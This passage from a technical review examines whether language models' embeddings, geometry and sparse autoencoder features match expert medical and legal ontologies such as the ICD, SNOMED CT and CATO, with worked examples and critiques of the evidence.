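Lin used recorded clinical interviews with 275 people who had also filled in questionnaires on depression and trauma, with 25 items in total. A model scored how similar each stretch of speech was to each item. Researchers often treat such scores as if they were answers, but the scores have a built-in structure. Let $e$ be the embedding of what someone says and $a_j$ the embedding of item $j$, scaled to length 1. The score is $p_j = a_j \cdot e$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $e$ across stretches of speech, then

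$$\text{Cov}(p_j, p_k) = a_j^\top \Sigma\, a_k.$$

If the speech varies equally in all directions, it carries no information about symptoms, and $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$. The covariance between the two scores is then $\sigma^2\, a_j \cdot a_k$, and their correlation is $a_j \cdot a_k$, the similarity of the two sentences. The embeddings of the two questionnaires' sleep items have a similarity of 0.90, so the scores for these items would correlate at 0.90 even if the speakers had never had trouble sleeping. This could produce a convincing map of symptoms from speech unrelated to them.

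Results from real speech resembled this case. With one embedding model, the structure of the scores correlated with the wording of the items at 0.68 in the first group of interviews and 0.63 in the second. It correlated less with the structure of people's answers, at 0.42 and 0.36, and these figures fell to 0.03 and 0.13 after Lin controlled for wording. The preregistered main test also found no match with the answers beyond wording. In simulations, this test detected a strong match 94% of the time but a moderate one only 15%, so a moderate match remains possible.

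Lin then gave each participant someone else's answers. The agreement between the two structures stayed exactly the same, because shuffling people doesn't change which questions correlate with each other. Shuffling did affect a separate score for each person's overall depression. With a model that judges whether speech supports or contradicts a statement, that score correlated with people's real totals at 0.54, and shuffling reduced the correlation to chance. The interviews therefore contained information about how distressed a person was, but little about which symptoms they had. The limitation exposed by the shuffle also applies to all the RSA results from Reddit. They compare groups, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise a particular person's condition.

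This evidence supports the second explanation, though less strongly than the drop to 0.03 suggests. People's answers also followed the wording of the items, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.43. Part of this may come from a habit of answering similar sentences alike, and *What are we really measuring?* argues that this habit is a problem for questionnaires in general. But two questions about sleep also have similar wording because they ask about the same problem, so controlling for wording removes the effect of shared content along with the effect of the habit. Lin's models were also small, and larger ones may pick up more from an interview than its wording.

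The answers behind HiTOP and the new hierarchy of Forbes and colleagues have the same problem, because the respondents were also reacting to sentences. Some of the 139 syndromes may hold together partly because of how the items were phrased. Self-report is therefore an imperfect standard for judging whether a model has learned about illness, and the DSM's committees don't offer a better one.

A better test than forums would use survey data like that of Forbes and colleagues, which could supply pairs of symptoms that people often report together but describe in unrelated words, and pairs that sound alike but seldom occur in the same person. The same symptoms could also be used to compare the expert schemes where they disagree. The DSM, for instance, lists low mood and disturbed sleep under one disorder, while Forbes and colleagues found them in different subfactors. If a model's distances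 matched how often symptoms occur together even when the wording suggested otherwise, similar phrasing could not explain the match, although the model might still have learned the pattern from published research.

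## Whether models represent broader and narrower categories

Nesting, the fourth sense of sharing a category, runs in one direction, since pneumonia is a kind of lung disease but not the reverse. Distances and Resnik's similarity are the same in both directions, so neither can express nesting. Word vectors do seem to have a geometry that can express it, though that geometry may come largely from which words appear together. Small models do poorly at linking concepts in medical ontologies to their parents until they are trained to do it.

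### A right angle between broad and narrow

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that moving from a broad category to a narrower one adds a direction at right angles to the broad category's direction. They study the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation and the token's own vector, multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.

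Their argument starts from what steering ought to do. A push towards "animal" should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour birds over mammals. If it did, the direction would stand for a mixture of "animal" and "bird". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and for all other words it must be zero. Write $\ell_B$ for the vector of a broad category and $\ell_N$ for that of a narrower one inside it. Park and colleagues prove that under these conditions

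$$\ell_B \cdot (\ell_N - \ell_B) = 0.$$

An invented example shows how this works:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Lung disease | (3, 0, 0) |
| Infectious disease | (0, 3, 0) |
| Asthma | (3, 0, 2) |
| Bacterial pneumonia | (3, 3, 1) |

Subtracting lung disease from bacterial pneumonia leaves (0, 3, 1), whose dot product with (3, 0, 0) is 0, so bacterial pneumonia counts as a lung disease. Subtracting bacterial pneumonia from lung disease leaves (0, −3, −1), whose dot product with (3, 3, 1) is −10, so lung disease does not count as a kind of bacterial pneumonia. The test depends on the order of the two concepts, whereas the distance between them is 3.2 in either order. Bacterial pneumonia also passes the test for infectious disease, so a concept can have two parents, as in SNOMED CT. Asthma passes only the test for lung disease. A push along (3, 0, 0) raises the scores of asthma and bacterial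 pneumonia by 9 each, so it favours neither.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-2B, with similar results for LLaMA-3-8B. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet and fitted a vector to 70% of the words in each. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the remaining members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The vectors for broad categories were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for what their subcategories add. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average. It changed the balance between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06 on average, although the change for individual pairs of mammal and reptile words typically differed from that average by about 1.2.

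*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* challenged the first version of the study. It ran the study's code on groups of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same right angles. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so the result might have nothing to do with hierarchy. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient controls and added several, but a later version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, still calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

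That is true of some of the theory's predictions. For example, the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal", and three random vectors would nearly always pass that test. The formula above is harder to satisfy by chance. If $\ell_B$ and $\ell_N$ are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between $\ell_B$ and $\ell_N - \ell_B$ is −0.71, not 0. When Park and colleagues gave each category a random parent, the cosines were far from 0.

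The overlap between word lists is a more serious problem. Every bird word is also on the list for animals, and the fitting gives all words on that list roughly the same score. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich", the right angles remained. They then drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's list was no longer entirely contained in its parent's. The real vectors still produced right angles, but the shuffled ones gave a cosine of around −0.2. This is the best evidence that meaning contributes, but the gap is modest, and the control only reduced the overlap, since about 70% of the child's words were still on the parent's list.

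### Hierarchy from word counts

Even if the right angles depend on meaning, they may not come from anything the model does with categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a very similar geometry from how often words appear near each other.

Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and this excess shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. Word2vec is an older method that learns one vector per word. The dot products of its vectors approximate the excess for each pair of words, so the pattern of excesses determines how the vectors are arranged.

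Suppose the table has four disease words. Each scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word from its chapter and 0.1 with the words from the other chapter. These vectors reproduce it:

| Word | Shared by all | Lung or digestive | Within lung | Within digestive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asthma | 0.65 | 0.57 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Appendicitis | 0.65 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.5 |
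| Acid reflux | 0.65 | −0.57 | 0 | −0.5 |

The dot product of pneumonia and asthma, for instance, is about 0.42 + 0.32 − 0.25, or 0.5. The split between lung and digestive diseases accounts for more of the table than either of the finer splits, partly because all four words contribute to it.

The same is true of larger trees. If the table depends only on distance in the tree, swapping two sibling branches leaves it unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that each main direction of the vectors then either treats all words at the same level alike or contrasts two sibling branches. The leading contrasts run from broad to fine. In a tree of organisms, the first separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

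The right angle also follows from only word counts and a list of lung diseases. If the vector for "lung disease" is the average of its two members, it is (0.65, 0.57, 0, 0). Subtracting this average from the vector for pneumonia leaves (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which is at a right angle to the average, as the formula of Park and colleagues requires. In Nava and Wyart's fuller model, the angles are close to right angles but not exact, even without noise in the counts.

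They checked the predictions on thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet. The main directions of both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's token vectors matched the theory much better than after the words were shuffled. Vectors computed from only the fitted exponential curve also gave nearly right angles between each parent's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own.

Finding this geometry in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model understands that a bird is a kind of animal, since a table of word counts produces the same geometry. It isn't evidence against understanding either. The argument explains how the geometry could arise, but a model might still use it to answer questions. Nava and Wyart note that their theory applies directly only to methods like word2vec and has not yet been extended to the training of large models.

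Like distance, co-occurrence can't show which of two categories is broader, because "owl" appears near "bird" exactly as often as "bird" appears near "owl". In the right-angle tests, that information comes from WordNet, since the researchers use its lists to decide which words belong under "animal".

Medicine would be a hard case for the theory. Diabetes and hypertension are far apart in the ICD but probably appear together often in medical writing. If there are many such pairs, co-occurrence won't fall steadily with distance in the ICD, and the vectors will partly reflect which diseases occur in the same people. WordNet's everyday nouns give little idea of how strong this effect would be.

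### From child to parent in the middle layers

These studies cover only the model's last step and words that are single tokens, which excludes most names of diseases. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, look at the layers in between and at names of any length. For each subject and each level of its hierarchy, they fit a linear map from the activation $s$ for a name, such as "Osaka", to the activation for its parent, "Japan":

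$$R(s) = W s + b$$

Applying the map in reverse to "Japan" gives a direction that Japan's members should share. The researchers used these directions to pick the parents of names from branches they had left out of training. They also used them to try to change the model's answers. For example, they subtracted the "part of France" direction from the activation for "Paris", added the "part of Germany" direction, and checked whether the model now rated Germany as more likely than France.

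In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions picked the right parent for 52% to 93% of names, with research topics lowest and organisations highest. The swaps worked in 35% to 67% of cases. The gap was much wider in Qwen3 14B, where the directions picked the right parent for 80% of organisms but swaps worked for only 12%. So, as with the diagnostic chapters, a parent can be readable from an activation even when swapping its direction rarely changes the answer. These figures cover only links the model could already recognise, because the researchers removed any it got wrong in a multiple-choice test.

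Some of the errors put a category inside a broader one that doesn't contain it. In Llama, the predicted chain for "dolphin" led correctly to Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then to fish. The chain for the Chinese city of Leping led to India and then to Eastern Asia, which doesn't include India. An ontology rules out such chains, because whatever belongs to a category also belongs to every category above it. Sakata and colleagues fit a separate map for each level, so their method doesn't require the levels to agree.

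None of the five subjects tested is medical, and there is reason to doubt that the results carry over to medicine. Maps trained on one subject often still identified the right parents in another, but the swaps worked far less often, and sometimes almost never.

### Predicting parents in SNOMED CT

The most direct medical test gives a model the names of two concepts and asks whether the first is a kind of the second. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, did this with the 364,352 concepts of SNOMED CT. They used a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a phrase into one embedding, with 33 million parameters. For every true parent, the test included ten false ones. In the easier version these were random concepts, and in the harder one they were mostly the child's siblings, as asthma might be for pneumonia. The F1 scores were:

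| Encoder | Random false parents | Mostly siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.297 | 0.213 |
| Retrained as an ordinary classifier | 0.888 | 0.743 |
| Retrained in hyperbolic space | 0.954 | 0.899 |

Answering "yes" to every pair would score 0.167. Against siblings, then, the original encoder barely beats a rule that ignores the names.

Hyperbolic space suits hierarchies because distances in it grow rapidly towards the edge, which leaves room for more and more branches. The retraining pulls each concept towards its parent, pushes it away from false parents, and places parents nearer the centre than their children. The score for "$x$ is a kind of $y$" is

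$$s(x, y) = -\big[\, d(x, y) + \lambda\,(r_y - r_x) \,\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two concepts, $r$ is a concept's distance from the centre, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen on separate data. The second term makes the score one-way. In an encoder that He and colleagues retrained on WordNet, "personal computer" and "computer" are 5.9 apart, and they lie 19.1 and 17.5 from the centre. With $\lambda = 1$, "a personal computer is a computer" scores −4.3 and the reverse scores −7.5.

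Most of the improvement on SNOMED CT comes from retraining of any kind, and hyperbolic space adds a smaller amount. Retraining on four million pairs would have improved the score little if the original encoder's embeddings had already marked which concepts contain which in a form that a simple comparison could detect. The score of 0.899 comes from the retrained model, which has learned the ontology, so it isn't evidence that the original encoder shared SNOMED CT's hierarchy.

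It is harder to tell how much information about parent categories the original encoder lacked. He et al. tested this by comparing the embedding of a sentence like "pneumonia is a lung disease" with that of the same sentence with "lung disease" blanked out. The embeddings may contain information about parents that this comparison misses. A probe trained on the unchanged embeddings would be a fairer test, but the study doesn't include one.

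Results from another ontology suggest that the encoder already had useful information before hyperbolic retraining. Retraining on WordNet raised its score on the Disease Ontology from 0.389 to 0.704 with random false parents, and from 0.235 to 0.566 with siblings. WordNet has only 605 entries under "disease", while the Disease Ontology has more than 10,000, so the encoder can't have learned most of those diseases from WordNet. It may have drawn on medical information from its original training, or just learned to use the wording, since someone without medical knowledge can tell that bacterial pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia. A comparison with simple word overlap would help to separate these explanations.

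Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Ontology Encoders*, added an ontology's other relations, such as the site of a disease, to the hyperbolic training and represented each one partly as a rotation. They tested the method on the Gene Ontology, the anatomy ontology Uberon and the medical terminology GALEN. They report where the correct answer ranked among all the concepts, rather than F1 scores. For held-out statements from the Gene Ontology, the correct answer came first 37% of the time, against 36% with the earlier hyperbolic method, but its average rank improved from 15,080 to 1,121. The extra relations therefore mainly kept correct answers from ranking very low. Yang and colleagues give no results for the encoder before retraining, so we can't tell from their study how much of these ontologies it already represented.

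The difference between nesting and similarity is clearest for phrases that SNOMED CT doesn't contain. In *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parents of such phrases. For example, "cold-induced tingling in fingers" belongs under "paresthesia of finger". They compared hyperbolic encoders with SapBERT, a model trained to give medical synonyms similar embeddings. The score for each query is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, and these scores are averaged, so a perfect result is 1.

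On a set of 55 disease phrases, SapBERT was better than the best hyperbolic encoder at finding the direct parent, scoring 0.38 against 0.30. When any ancestor up to four steps above the direct parent also counted, the hyperbolic encoder reached 0.50 and SapBERT only 0.39. Similarity is often enough to find a close parent, whose name tends to resemble the phrase, but it was almost no help in finding the broader categories above.

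All these encoders have roughly 110 million parameters or fewer, which is tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what a large model represents.

### Typical and untypical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared language models with classic psychology experiments in which people judged how well everyday items fit categories such as birds and furniture. Groups formed from the models' embeddings matched the broad human categories well above chance. But the closeness of an item's embedding to that of its category name correlated only weakly with how typical people found the item.

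In the exact geometry described by Park and colleagues, every bird word has the same dot product with the bird vector, so the geometry can't represent some birds as more typical than others. The dot products of real vectors vary around that value. This variation could reflect typicality, but the weak agreement with human ratings gives little reason to expect that it does.

Expert ontologies also usually leave out how typical a case is of its category. A heart attack without chest pain gets the same ICD-10 code as a textbook case, and a patient with five symptoms of a major depressive episode meets the DSM's definition just as one with nine does. A model that did not represent typicality could therefore match the ontology better than it matched the concepts of the clinicians who use that ontology.

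The medical evidence for the same pattern of good broad groups and poor detail is suggestive but indirect. The *ClinVec* vectors barely reflected how relevant clinicians found related codes, but they didn't come from a language model. The original encoder that He and colleagues tested also did worse when the false parents were siblings. Neither result measures typicality. To test it, clinicians could, for example, rate how typical different descriptions of a heart attack are, such as one with crushing chest pain and one with only tiredness and nausea, keeping length and wording similar. Researchers could then check whether the ratings predict how far each description lies along the model's direction for heart attack.

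## Whether the model's own features match expert categories

Nearly all the experiments so far started from the experts' labels. Zhang and Ashley, for example, looked for the SAE feature that best separated passages with a given legal factor from those without it, so every factor was guaranteed a match. To test the fifth sense of sharing a category, researchers instead train an SAE without labels, work out what its features respond to, and only then compare them with an ontology. In medicine, this has produced some features that doctors would probably recognise but that don't correspond to ICD categories. It is much less clear how many of these mismatches come from the models rather than the SAEs, because another SAE can divide the same activations differently.

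### Models that read hospital records

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* makes the most direct comparison with the ICD. The model it examines is a transformer, like most language models, but it was trained on electronic health records (EHRs) from MIMIC-IV instead of prose. These records store a hospital stay as a series of coded events, such as test results, drugs and diagnoses. The model's categories are therefore only an indirect guide to those of a language model, whose training text probably includes medical textbooks and the ICD itself.

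The researchers trained SAEs on the model's activations and had a language model describe what the features respond to. They conclude that the model has learned a clinical ontology distinct from the ICD. Its features are organised by prevalence, whereas the ICD groups a rare heart disease with a common one because both affect the heart. Some individual features also seem to match known syndromes, and these build on simpler features in earlier layers.

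Feature activity also aligned with held-out disease labels based on the ICD. This is compatible with the claim of a distinct ontology. A feature could pick out patients with heart failure while the features most like it picked out other common conditions of old age. The model and the ICD would then both have a category for heart failure but place it near different conditions.

The role of prevalence is harder to interpret. A model that predicts hospital events has to learn how common they are, so it may well organise them that way, but SAE training also favours common events because it minimises average error. The feature descriptions also need a control, because language models are good at finding a theme in almost anything. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which features from SAEs trained on transformers with random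 weights still received plausible descriptions.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) examines such features more closely in FlatASCEND, a small model with 14.5 million parameters that reads each event as one token. Each SAE has 3,072 features, 16 of which can be active at once. In the SAEs for an outpatient dataset, 46% of the features at the input respond to a single kind of event. By layer 6, the average feature responds to about 30 kinds.

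Sainsbury and colleagues call the layer-6 features clinical concepts, and some deserve the name. One feature from the MIMIC-IV data responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of patients sedated on a ventilator. Another responds mainly to high levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and also to a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. Neither combination is an ICD disease category, though a doctor in intensive care would probably recognise both situations. But some of the features may be vague rather than abstract. The outpatient model distinguishes only 220 kinds of event, so a feature that responds to 30 of them covers about one in seven.

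*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sparse autoencoder in which each feature has its own time windows and a small set of clinical variables. Four clinicians gave its features average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40, presumably out of 5. However, the training also rewards features whose variables come from a single body system, such as the heart or the kidneys, using a list of systems supplied by the researchers. Part of an expert ontology is therefore built into the features, even though no one labels the concepts.

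*HH-SAE* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports three physiological groups among 3,820 patients whom the hospital's codes recorded only as diabetic. The SAE's inputs were 29 facts about each patient, including laboratory results and other diagnoses, rather than another model's activations. The finding is therefore about how patients differ, and there is no model whose categories we could compare with the ICD's.

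### Attaching expert terms to features

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) linked unlabelled features to medical codes before these studies did. In *Beyond Label Attention*, they trained SAEs on a language model with 110 million parameters that assigns ICD codes to hospital notes. To find which codes a feature was related to, they removed the feature from a token's embedding and recorded which codes became less likely.

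They used these links to explain why the model often gave a lot of attention to words like "and" when assigning a specific code, such as the one for an infected surgical wound. The SAE showed that the embedding of "and" contained a feature for wounds that fail to heal, presumably picked up from the surrounding text. For 91% of such words, the assigned code was among the ten codes most closely linked to at least one strongly active feature.

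The test was lenient, though. A feature counted as strongly active if it was in roughly the top 3.5% for that word. The SAE had more than 5,700 features, so up to about 200 could each contribute ten codes for a single word. The researchers also appear to have built the links from the same notes they tested on. More importantly, the model had learned to assign ICD codes, so we would expect some of its features to match those codes.

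*MedConcept* (2026) applies a similar idea to Merlin, a model of CT scans. It finds features without using labels, then names them with terms derived from UMLS, a vocabulary that links SNOMED CT, the ICD and many other medical terminologies. A language model checked the top 25 concepts for each scan. In one dataset, it typically confirmed about 30% to 35% of them and was uncertain about fewer than 10%, so it judged more than half to be absent or contradicted. It is hard to tell whether the features, their names or the checking was at fault.

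Even a category that the model represents well may not have a feature to itself. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* measures this with a Concept Fragmentation Score, the effective number of features that a clinical concept uses. An effective number gives little weight to features that barely contribute. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $q_i$ of a concept's activity, one common formula is

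$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

Ten features with equal shares give $N = 10$. If one feature accounts for 91% and the other nine for 1% each, $N$ is about 1.2.

The researchers trained the features of a medical image model to follow UMLS terms taken from radiologists' reports. On new chest X-rays, the score fell from 76.9 to 22.3, while the features reconstructed the model's activations as well as before. Without further training, the score also fell on three other collections of X-rays.

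This doesn't show how the image model divides up diseases without UMLS. Better agreement after training on an ontology shows only that the training worked, as with the encoders that He and colleagues retrained on SNOMED CT. The figure of 76.9 doesn't describe the model without an ontology either, because the features behind it were also trained on one, by a different method. A third method made fragmentation worse. The same activations can evidently produce both tidy and fragmented features, and reconstruction quality can't be used to determine which are the model's own.

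### How splitting and absorption create mismatches

The main objection to comparing an SAE's features with an ontology is that the result depends on the SAE's settings, such as the size of its dictionary. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes a feature for mathematics that splits into features for subjects such as geometry and topology. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, and none is left for punctuation in general, even though the model may rely on the general category.

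The same could happen to an ICD chapter. A large SAE might have features for angina, heart attack and heart failure but none for circulatory disease, while a smaller SAE trained on the same activations has the broad feature. A researcher using the large SAE would report that the model's categories are finer than the ICD's chapters, and one using the smaller SAE would report that they match. *Glyph* (2026), a system for interpreting clinical images, reports and laboratory data, tries to avoid this problem with nested dictionaries. A small set of features has to reconstruct the data by itself, which forces it to cover broad concepts, and larger sets add finer distinctions.

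Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature survives with gaps in it. Suppose that a model's activation for every circulatory disease contains a direction $u$, and that heart attacks add a second direction $v$ at right angles to it. Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Directions | Strengths for a heart attack | Strengths for another circulatory disease |
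|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $u$ and $v$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Absorbed | $u$ and $u + v$ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

SAE training penalises the total strength, which is lower for heart attacks in the absorbed dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the average penalty for the general case as

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the share of cases with both properties, $p_{10}$ is the share with only the broad one, and $\delta$ measures how much of the broad direction the narrow feature has absorbed. If a fifth of circulatory cases are heart attacks, full absorption lowers the penalty from 1.2 to 1. (In the many SAEs that fix the length of every direction at 1, the penalty would fall only to about 1.08.) Training similarly favors absorption in SAEs that keep only the largest strengths, because absorption frees a place for another feature.

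In this example, the model represents every heart attack as a circulatory disease, but the absorbed dictionary's circulatory feature is inactive for heart attacks. Someone who looked only at the features would wrongly conclude that the model departs from the ICD. If the feature were otherwise perfect, its AUC for the chapter would be $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$. That is within the range of the best single features for ICD chapters in the Qwen models, so absorption could account for some of their errors.

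*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which the broad feature comes to mean "none of the narrower categories". The ICD also has categories like this, such as "other forms of heart disease", but it includes them so that every case can be counted, whereas an SAE learns them because they reduce the number of features active at once.

Researchers usually measure absorption with spelling, where the right answer is obvious. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how they train a probe to find the direction for a word's first letter, select the features that best indicate that letter, and count the words those features miss. A feature for words beginning with S might miss "short". According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, average absorption rates reach about 0.35 and rise with the dictionary's size and sparsity.

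This procedure assumes that the model represents the category and then checks whether the features have gaps. It works for first letters, but it can't settle whether a model represents an ICD chapter, because it assumes that the model does. A missing feature is also weak evidence of a missing category. When Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV from the first 48 hours of a stay, FlatASCEND's full activations reached an AUC of 0.914, the SAE's features 0.836, and simple event counts 0.864. The features had therefore lost useful information that was in the activations.

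Small or badly tuned dictionaries can make the opposite error and merge properties that often occur together. Perhaps this is why a single feature was the best match for both reverse-engineering factors in one of the legal models. Merging is a particular problem for syndromes, which are by definition groups of signs that occur together. A feature that matches a syndrome could mean that the model represents those signs as a unit, or that the SAE had too few features to represent them separately.

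### Different runs, different features

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs with three seeds and treated two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Only 21% of the features at layer 6 recurred across the runs, compared with 42% at the input. The features for sedation and high troponin might therefore be missing from another run, and the researchers present them only as illustrations.

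They cite 30% for large language models and suggest that their own figure is lower because FlatASCEND is small and has a narrow vocabulary. But Gerasimov and colleagues found much better agreement in GPT-2, which is also small by current standards. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each. With the same threshold, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Stability clearly varies a great deal between models and SAEs, so a study that interprets individual features needs to measure how stable those features are.

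### Hierarchies made from features

An ontology also has levels, and features can be arranged into levels after they are extracted. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested this with six types of SAE on image models. For most types, they placed a narrow feature under a broad one if the broad feature was usually active when the narrow one was. With a standard SAE, about a third of the features fitted into such a hierarchy, and most of the hierarchy had only two levels. ICD-10 has at least four, from chapters down to subcategories.

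Absorption is part of the reason. If the feature for tennis is inactive in pictures of tennis rackets, the method can't place rackets under tennis. Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which both features are active but the broad one tends to weaken as the narrow one strengthens. One SAE with nested limits on the number of active features did produce a deeper hierarchy. Another, with a fixed two-level hierarchy, activated broad and narrow features together as intended, but the supposedly narrow features were usually no more specific than the broad ones above them.

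These problems were similar across three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute them mainly to how SAEs are trained. That supports the objection that the SAE influences which categories are found. But some oddities do seem to come from the model. In CLIP, which learned from images with captions, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards all fell under one feature for "pool". A hierarchy of medical features could likewise group concepts because they share a word.

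Text models also show some evidence of structure. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, linked features of a Gemma model that were active in the same parts of a biology textbook. The resulting map largely followed the book's chapters and subchapters. But the researchers chose the features partly because they were active mainly in particular chapters, which makes that result more likely. The links also come from what the book discusses together, so they may reflect the book's organisation more than the model's.

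### What survives a change of dictionary

Even so, SAE features are not arbitrary. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the features that recurred in nearly every run harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments and punctuation, so a comparison with an ontology could leave them out and probably lose little.

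Although the directions of the unstable features varied across runs, together they covered much the same subspace of the activation space. In two dimensions, for instance, arrows pointing north and east cover the same plane as arrows pointing north-east and south-east. An expert category might correspond to a stable subspace without matching any one feature. It would then fail the fifth sense as strictly defined, but only because the SAE had to represent the subspace with particular directions.

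Agreement between seeds is not enough evidence, though. Absorption lowers the training loss, so training pushes every run toward the same gaps. The runs also have to start independently. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAE features more stable, attributes the apparent success of an earlier method to runs that shared a starting point. A category that appears with different seeds, dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity would be better evidence.

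Interventions offer another check, because they test what a feature does in the model. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses them on networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds found quite different features, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between the best matches. The researchers also measured how localised the features' physical effects were, and this measure stayed stable when they retrained the physics networks themselves. Properties of a whole set of features may be more reliable than the individual features, although a result from physics equations may not hold for diagnoses.

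The clinical evidence from interventions is mixed. The hospital-record study used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations with values from another input. Changing features in earlier layers measurably affected the later features they were thought to influence. Sainsbury and colleagues tried to disrupt FlatASCEND's link between warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, and a high result on the INR, the blood test that measures warfarin's effect. They ran four versions of the experiment, removing or weakening the features for high INR. In three versions, the effect was larger than the average effect of random features, but in none of the four was it clearly outside the random range. They also describe a study of two medical language models in which interventions on SAE features improved one model's performance on a retrieval task and worsened the other's.

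Even a successful intervention may not show that a feature has the right boundaries. In the absorbed dictionary above, removing the heart attack feature takes away both $u$ and $v$. The model's answers about heart attacks would probably change, so the feature would pass the test even though it combines two things that the model represents separately. For splitting, the review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study showing that the narrower features have distinct causal roles in the reported case.

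Such a study would be feasible in medicine. Researchers could find the features for heart attack and angina in several SAE dictionaries and remove them one at a time. If the model treats the two conditions as separate categories, removing either feature should change its predictions about that condition and leave those about the other mostly intact. Researchers could then remove only the part that the two features' directions share. If that disrupted predictions about circulatory diseases in general, the model would be using the broader category, whether or not any SAE had a feature for it.

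## What a mismatch can mean in medicine and in law

When an SAE's circulatory feature is inactive for heart attacks, the mismatch with the ICD could come from the model, the SAE or the ICD's categories. If it comes from the model, its consequences differ between medicine and law. A model's division of a disease in two may reflect a distinction that doctors have missed, whereas its division of a legal category doesn't change the law.

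### Four kinds of mismatch

A model's category can be coarser than an expert's, finer than it or cut across it, or the model may have no such category at all. Let $A$ be the cases in an expert category and $B$ the cases in whichever of the model's categories fits it best. Two numbers describe the fit:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

| Mismatch | Coverage | Purity | Clinical example | Legal example |
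|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser | High | Low | ICD-10 has separate codes for heart attacks in the front and lower walls of the heart, but the model has one category for both. | CATO separates information known to competitors (F20) from information available from public sources (F24), but the model has one category for both. |
| Finer | Low | High | The model separates heart failure with weak pumping from heart failure with a stiff heart muscle, but the WHO's ICD-10 does not. | The model separates "more likely than not" from "reasonably likely", but the ontology has one concept for both. |
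| Cross-cutting | Partial | Partial | The model groups patients sedated on a ventilator, who may have pneumonia, a head injury or something else. | The model groups factors about security measures, but one of them favours the plaintiff (F6, measures taken) and another the defendant (F19, none taken). |
| Missing | Low | Low | No category in the model fits the ICD-10 chapter for symptoms and abnormal findings that belong nowhere else. | The model links buying or inheriting a thing directly to the right to sell it, with no category of ownership in between. |

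Most of these examples are illustrations, but some evidence supports a few of them. Zhang and Ashley found that F20 and F24 share their best single feature in Qwen3-1.7B. Probes on the full activations detected both factors almost perfectly, so the model is coarser than CATO only if we require one feature per factor. The heart failure example depends on the edition of the ICD, because the American ICD-10-CM has separate codes for the two forms.

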